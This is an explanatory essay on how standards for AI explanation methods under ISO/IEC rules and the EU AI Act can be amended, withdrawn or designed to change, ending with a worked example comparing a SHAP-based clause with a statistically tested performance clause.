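Under the new edition of the *Directives, Part 1* (ISO/IEC, 2026), which came into force on 5 October, every document has a stability date, the end of the period in which the committee expects to leave it unchanged. Before that date, the committee has to decide whether to confirm, revise, amend or withdraw the document. A first edition's stability date can be at most five years away. Each confirmation can then add up to 12 years, and a committee can confirm a document as often as it likes.

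ISO (2026) told its members that stability dates would replace periodic reviews from 1 May 2027. Under the earlier rules, a Technical Specification such as TS 6254 came up for review after three years, sooner than a full standard. The new rules set the same maximum periods for both. If the committee chose the longest periods, the 2025 list of methods in TS 6254 could remain in place until 2030 and, after one confirmation, until 2042.

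The committee can start a revision at any time before then, or bring the stability date forward. It also has some narrower options.

| Route | What it can change | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Clarification | Nothing, it only explains the text | Experts answer within four weeks of accepting the request |
| Correction | Errors and ambiguities that crept in by accident | Not for information that has become outdated |
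| Amendment | One part of the document | The rest is closed to comment, and a third amendment leads to a new edition |
| Revision | The whole document | The project must reach approval within 36 months, or 48 with an extension for a full standard |
| Withdrawal | Removes the whole document | A vote by correspondence takes at least six weeks |

The two quickest routes can't change requirements or update outdated information, so they can't remove a method that new research has discredited. Withdrawal would remove the sound methods along with the failed one. An amendment is therefore the best way to delete a single method from TS 6254. The final vote would take eight weeks and require approval from two-thirds of the participating countries that vote. The committee could finish within months if its members wanted to, but just over a third of the voting countries could keep the method on the list.

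A participating country can appeal against a committee's inaction, but only on limited grounds such as a breach of procedure or harm to trade, safety or health. In *Updated ISO/IEC Directives* (2026), a long-standing member of ISO/IEC's information security committee warns that the new deadlines may encourage obstruction. A country that dislikes a project can raise side issues until time runs out and ISO cancels the project. The same tactic would work against an amendment.

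Documents that cite a standard can also keep a method in use after ISO/IEC have removed it. A dated reference, such as "ISO/IEC TS 6254:2025", always means that edition, while an undated one, "ISO/IEC TS 6254", means the latest. A bank that signed a ten-year contract with a dated reference would still be following the 2025 list when the contract ended. An undated reference avoids this problem, but it commits both parties to future editions they haven't seen.

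### How a harmonised standard changes

The European Commission has to assess each new edition of a harmonised standard and cite it in the Official Journal. Until it does, the presumption of conformity stays with the old edition. About three months passed between the announcement of EN 18286 and its legal effect. During such a wait, a firm that switched to a better method from the new edition would lose the presumption unless it also kept following the old one.

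An undated reference inside the harmonised standard would avoid the wait for a new citation. For example, the standard could require "a method listed in ISO/IEC TS 6254", and the list could change without the standard being cited again. But this would let an international committee change which methods European law presumes to conform, without any check by the Commission, which is a good reason to use dated references in harmonised standards.

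If a cited edition turns out to be defective, a member state or the European Parliament can file a formal objection under Article 11 of the European Union's Regulation 1025/2012, and must explain in detail why the standard does not entirely satisfy the legal requirements it is meant to cover. The European Commission then consults a committee or other experts and decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. Because the standard is already cited, representatives of the member states also vote on the decision. The Commission's web page *Notification system* lists its decisions on formal objections.

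Restricting a standard's citation might suit explanation methods well, since the Commission could in principle keep the citation for credit scorecards and remove it for language models. But a researcher or loan applicant who discovered that a method fails could not object herself. She would have to persuade a government or the Parliament to do it. The objector would also have to show that the standard falls short of Article 13 of the AI Act, which is hard because the article is vague.

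Withdrawing the citation would leave firms without a standard. Article 41 of the AI Act lets the Commission fill some gaps with its own common specifications, and firms that follow these also get a presumption of conformity. The Commission can do this if, for example, the standards bodies miss their deadline or deliver a text that does too little to protect fundamental rights. It must also have cited no suitable harmonised standard and not expect to cite one soon. The article seems to have been written for standards that are late or never delivered, so lawyers might dispute whether it covers a standard that lost its citation.

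*Common Specifications*, a policy brief from Kommerskollegium, Sweden's National Board of Trade, describes the procedure for drafting these specifications as unclear and calls for safeguards to keep them from undermining the European standards system. There is still a case for an alternative to that system. An evaluation of the regulation, filed with the Council of the EU in 2025, found that the three European standards bodies may lack an incentive to work faster because the Commission can send its requests only to them. A common specification might be quicker to write and replace, but if it named a method, it would entrench that method just as a standard would.

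### The October 2025 decision

By 2025 the standards for the AI Act were late. A presentation to the Council of the EU that year listed difficulties including technical complexity and the many experts who were new to drafting standards. In October, CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called an exceptional and temporary package of measures to have the standards ready by the end of 2026.

National bodies normally vote on a draft at the public enquiry and again, formally, on the finished text. Under the October decision, a draft that wins the enquiry vote can skip the formal vote. JTC 21 then addresses the enquiry comments in the next version, which it is to start preparing immediately after publication. The decision also created a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts before the enquiry.

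ISO/IEC also let a committee skip the final vote, but only if the draft needs no technical changes. Under the European decision, a draft can become a standard while serious technical comments remain unanswered. Suppose a draft on transparency required feature attribution, and one country submitted experiments in which attributions misidentified what drove a language model's output. If enough countries had voted for the draft, JTC 21 could publish it unchanged. The Commission could still refuse to cite the standard. If the Commission did cite it, providers would start building feature attribution into their software, and the country's comment could not be addressed until the second edition.

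The decision could affect the draft on human oversight, whose enquiry recently ended. If the vote was positive, JTC 21 could publish the draft before dealing with the comments.

MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is ‘exceptional,’ EU standard-setters say* (2025) reported that several key people involved in the work opposed the move. According to CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (2025), critics thought that a smaller drafting group and fewer steps would weaken the principle of consensus. Supporters replied that the public enquiry remained open to everyone. Another argument for the move is that providers need something to follow before the high-risk rules apply in December 2027, and that a committee can learn from how firms use a first edition. CMS told its clients to expect early revisions.

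But the decision is more likely to entrench first drafts than to speed up their revision, because it sets when work on the second edition will start but not when it must finish. EN 18286 took almost a year to go from enquiry draft to legal effect, so the first edition of another standard would probably stay in force for at least that long while the second was prepared. A binding date for the second edition would change this assessment, because firms would then know not to build too much on the first.

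The technical boards also decided in September 2025 to postpone any new AI project outside the Commission's request, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The pause was to last until the enquiries on the requested standards were over and the working groups had dealt with the comments. Any separate proposal for a European standard for testing explanations would have had to wait.

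### Writing a clause that can change

Drafters can write the first edition of a standard so that it is easier to change later. A performance-based clause still applies if a method fails, because it doesn't name one. World Trade Organization rules already direct governments to base technical regulations on performance instead of design where appropriate, and US credit law requires accurate reasons for a refusal without prescribing how to find them. However, somebody has to develop, run and check a test of the result, and a firm can abuse such a clause by choosing the easiest test that an assessor will accept.

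Many firms would still prefer a list of methods they can safely use. A standard could keep the requirement in its main text and list the methods in an annex or a register, along with the kind of model on which each has passed a test. An ordinary annex can change only by amendment, but a register can change faster under the ISO/IEC rules for standards kept as databases, which IEC uses for graphical symbols. These databases have no stability date, and their owners review them continuously. After a change request, preparation normally takes up to four weeks and evaluation eight, and then the national bodies vote.

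A register needs a permanent team of experts. The team needs members from only five countries, so a vendor with friendly experts in a few of them could delay the removal of its method. In Europe, the Commission would also have to decide whether each change to the register needs a new citation. Requiring one would take away much of the register's speed, but not requiring one would let the team change the effect of the law on its own.

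A method normally stays on a standard's list until a committee removes it, but a listing with an expiry date lapses unless somebody presents new evidence that the method works. ISO/IEC have a precedent in the Publicly Available Specification, a type of document for urgent market needs that is withdrawn automatically unless it becomes another type of document within six years. Letting a whole explanation standard expire this way would be risky, since firms might be left with nothing to follow, so it is better to put the date on each method. Even then, somebody has to pay for new tests of methods that still work, and the sellers of a rival method could use their influence to block a renewal.

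A committee could instead commit in advance to reviewing a method if certain evidence appears. For example, if two independent teams found that a method missed the real reason in more than a fifth of trials on a model in commercial use, the committee might have to decide within 12 weeks whether to keep it. The formal objection works somewhat like this, because a detailed complaint from a member state obliges the Commission to decide. Someone would have to screen the evidence, and a vendor could pay for studies designed to trigger reviews of its competitors' methods. The committee could make this harder by accepting only preregistered studies with shared data. Firms that depend on a method, by contrast, would lobby for a threshold that hardly any study could meet.

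A standard could also require providers to validate their explanation method again for each major new model, as car makers must test each new type of car. The computing cost would be manageable. At the speed TracLLM reached on long documents, explaining 200 outputs would take 20 to 37 hours. Preparing the test cases would probably cost more than the computing. A provider could avoid the duty by calling every update minor, and a developer can change a hosted model without telling the lender. The clause should therefore define a major change by its effect, for example a different decision in more than 2% of a fixed set of cases.

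Firms will often be the first to notice that a method has failed, so a standard could also require them to report known failures to whoever keeps the register. Makers of medical devices already have to report serious incidents to regulators. The main drawback is legal risk, because a firm that reports a failure gives evidence to everyone who received a wrong explanation. The firm may prefer not to look for failures, and rivals may exaggerate any they find. A reporting duty works better alongside compulsory testing, which makes it harder for a firm to remain ignorant.

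### Small firms and assessors

Frequent changes are hardest on small firms. A lender with one compliance officer can't repeat a set of tests every time a register changes. Stability dates are useful because they let users rely on a document without unforeseen changes, which is partly why ISO/IEC introduced them.

The software firms that supply the lenders could do most of the testing. A firm with 300 customers could test each model once and share the result with all of them. The register could add new methods only once a year and remove failed ones immediately, with a few months for firms to switch. The lenders would still pay for some of this through higher software prices. But a stable standard that keeps a failed method can also be expensive for a small lender, because following the standard would not protect the lender under the GDPR if its explanation was wrong.

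Another objection is that open clauses leave too much to the judgement of assessors. Two assessors could reach opposite conclusions about the same method, and an assessor paid by the provider has a reason to be lenient. The problem is worse under the AI Act, because for most Annex III uses, including credit scoring, the assessor is the provider itself, which wants to sell the system.

Drafters can limit this discretion by specifying the number of trials, the pass mark, who chooses the cases and which records an authority may inspect, but any of these details may become outdated. The statistical rules are the safest to specify because they don't depend on how the model works, while the test cases need to change as models do.

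### One clause in two versions

The following clause is an illustration and does not come from any published or draft standard.

- Version A: "For each refusal, the provider shall report the SHAP value of every input."
- Version B: "The provider shall show that its explanation method identifies planted reasons, with the lower 95% confidence bound on its success rate at or above 90%."

The success rate in a test is only an estimate of how often the method would succeed in the long run, and the lower confidence bound allows for bad estimates. If the method succeeds in a share p of n trials, the lower end of the 95% interval devised by the statistician Edwin Wilson is:

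(p + z²/2n − z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96

| Correct | Trials | Success rate | Lower bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 186 | 200 | 93% | 88.6% | Fail |
| 188 | 200 | 94% | 89.8% | Fail |
| 189 | 200 | 94.5% | 90.4% | Pass |
| 194 | 200 | 97% | 93.6% | Pass |
| 372 | 400 | 93% | 90.1% | Pass |

The method in the first row was right in 93% of 200 trials but still fails, because a method with a long-run success rate slightly below 90% could plausibly do as well in that many trials. With 400 trials, 93% is enough to pass. A provider that can afford only a small test therefore needs a better method to pass, which is another disadvantage for small firms.

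Now suppose a provider replaces its small credit model, which used a table of figures, with a language model that reads the whole file. SHAP identified 194 of 200 planted reasons on the old model but identifies only 150 of 200 on the new one.

Under version A, the provider runs SHAP on the new model, reports the values and complies. The explanations are now wrong much more often, but the clause doesn't require anyone to check. If the provider discovers a better method, it still has to report SHAP values until the committee revises the clause. Under ISO/IEC's rules, the revision could take three years to reach approval, and a harmonised standard would then also need a new citation.

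Under version B, 150 correct answers give a lower bound of 68.6%, so SHAP fails. The provider has to find another method, return to the old model or prove compliance without the standard. Other providers can continue to use SHAP on models where it passes. The committee doesn't have to revise the standard. But this works only if the provider has to repeat the test for the new model. Otherwise, it could keep the old result of 194 on file and comply as easily as under version A.

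Every method might fail on the new model. Providers would then press the committee to lower the pass mark, and could argue that the standard had become useless for the best models. The committee would have to choose between having no presumption of conformity for these models and giving one to explanations that are often wrong. It could resist the pressure more easily if it had stated in advance what evidence would justify a different pass mark.

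Version B also needs protection against cheating. A method that named every line of an applicant's file would identify every planted reason, so the clause has to limit how many reasons a method may name. A provider could also repeat the test until its method passed. A method with a true success rate of exactly 90% has a 1.7% chance of passing a 200-trial test, but a 29% chance of passing at least one of 20 such tests. Providers should therefore have to register each test before they run it and report all the results.

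Even an honest pass can be misleading if the planted reasons are unlike natural ones. Suppose the testers always plant the reason in a single sentence, and the method finds 97% of these. Suppose also that half of the refusals in real files depend on an impression built up over many pages, and the method identifies only 40% of those reasons. If it still finds 97% of the rest, its success rate on real refusals is 68.5%, although it passed with a lower bound of 93.6%. The bound accounts for chance in the sample of planted reasons, but not for the difference between planted and natural ones. Running more trials would make the estimate for planted reasons more precise without correcting for that difference.

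Testers can reduce this problem by planting several kinds of reason and setting a pass mark for each, but each kind needs many trials. With 50 trials per kind, a perfect score gives a lower bound of 92.9%, but a single mistake lowers it to 89.5%, which fails the method. Testing four kinds 200 times each would take 800 trials. Testers should also take real refusals, change the factor that the explanation names and check whether the decision changes. This can expose a false reason in a natural case, though it can't show that the explanation included every important reason. The kinds of planted reason should be listed in the register instead of the clause, so that testers can add a new kind when they find one in real files that the method missed.
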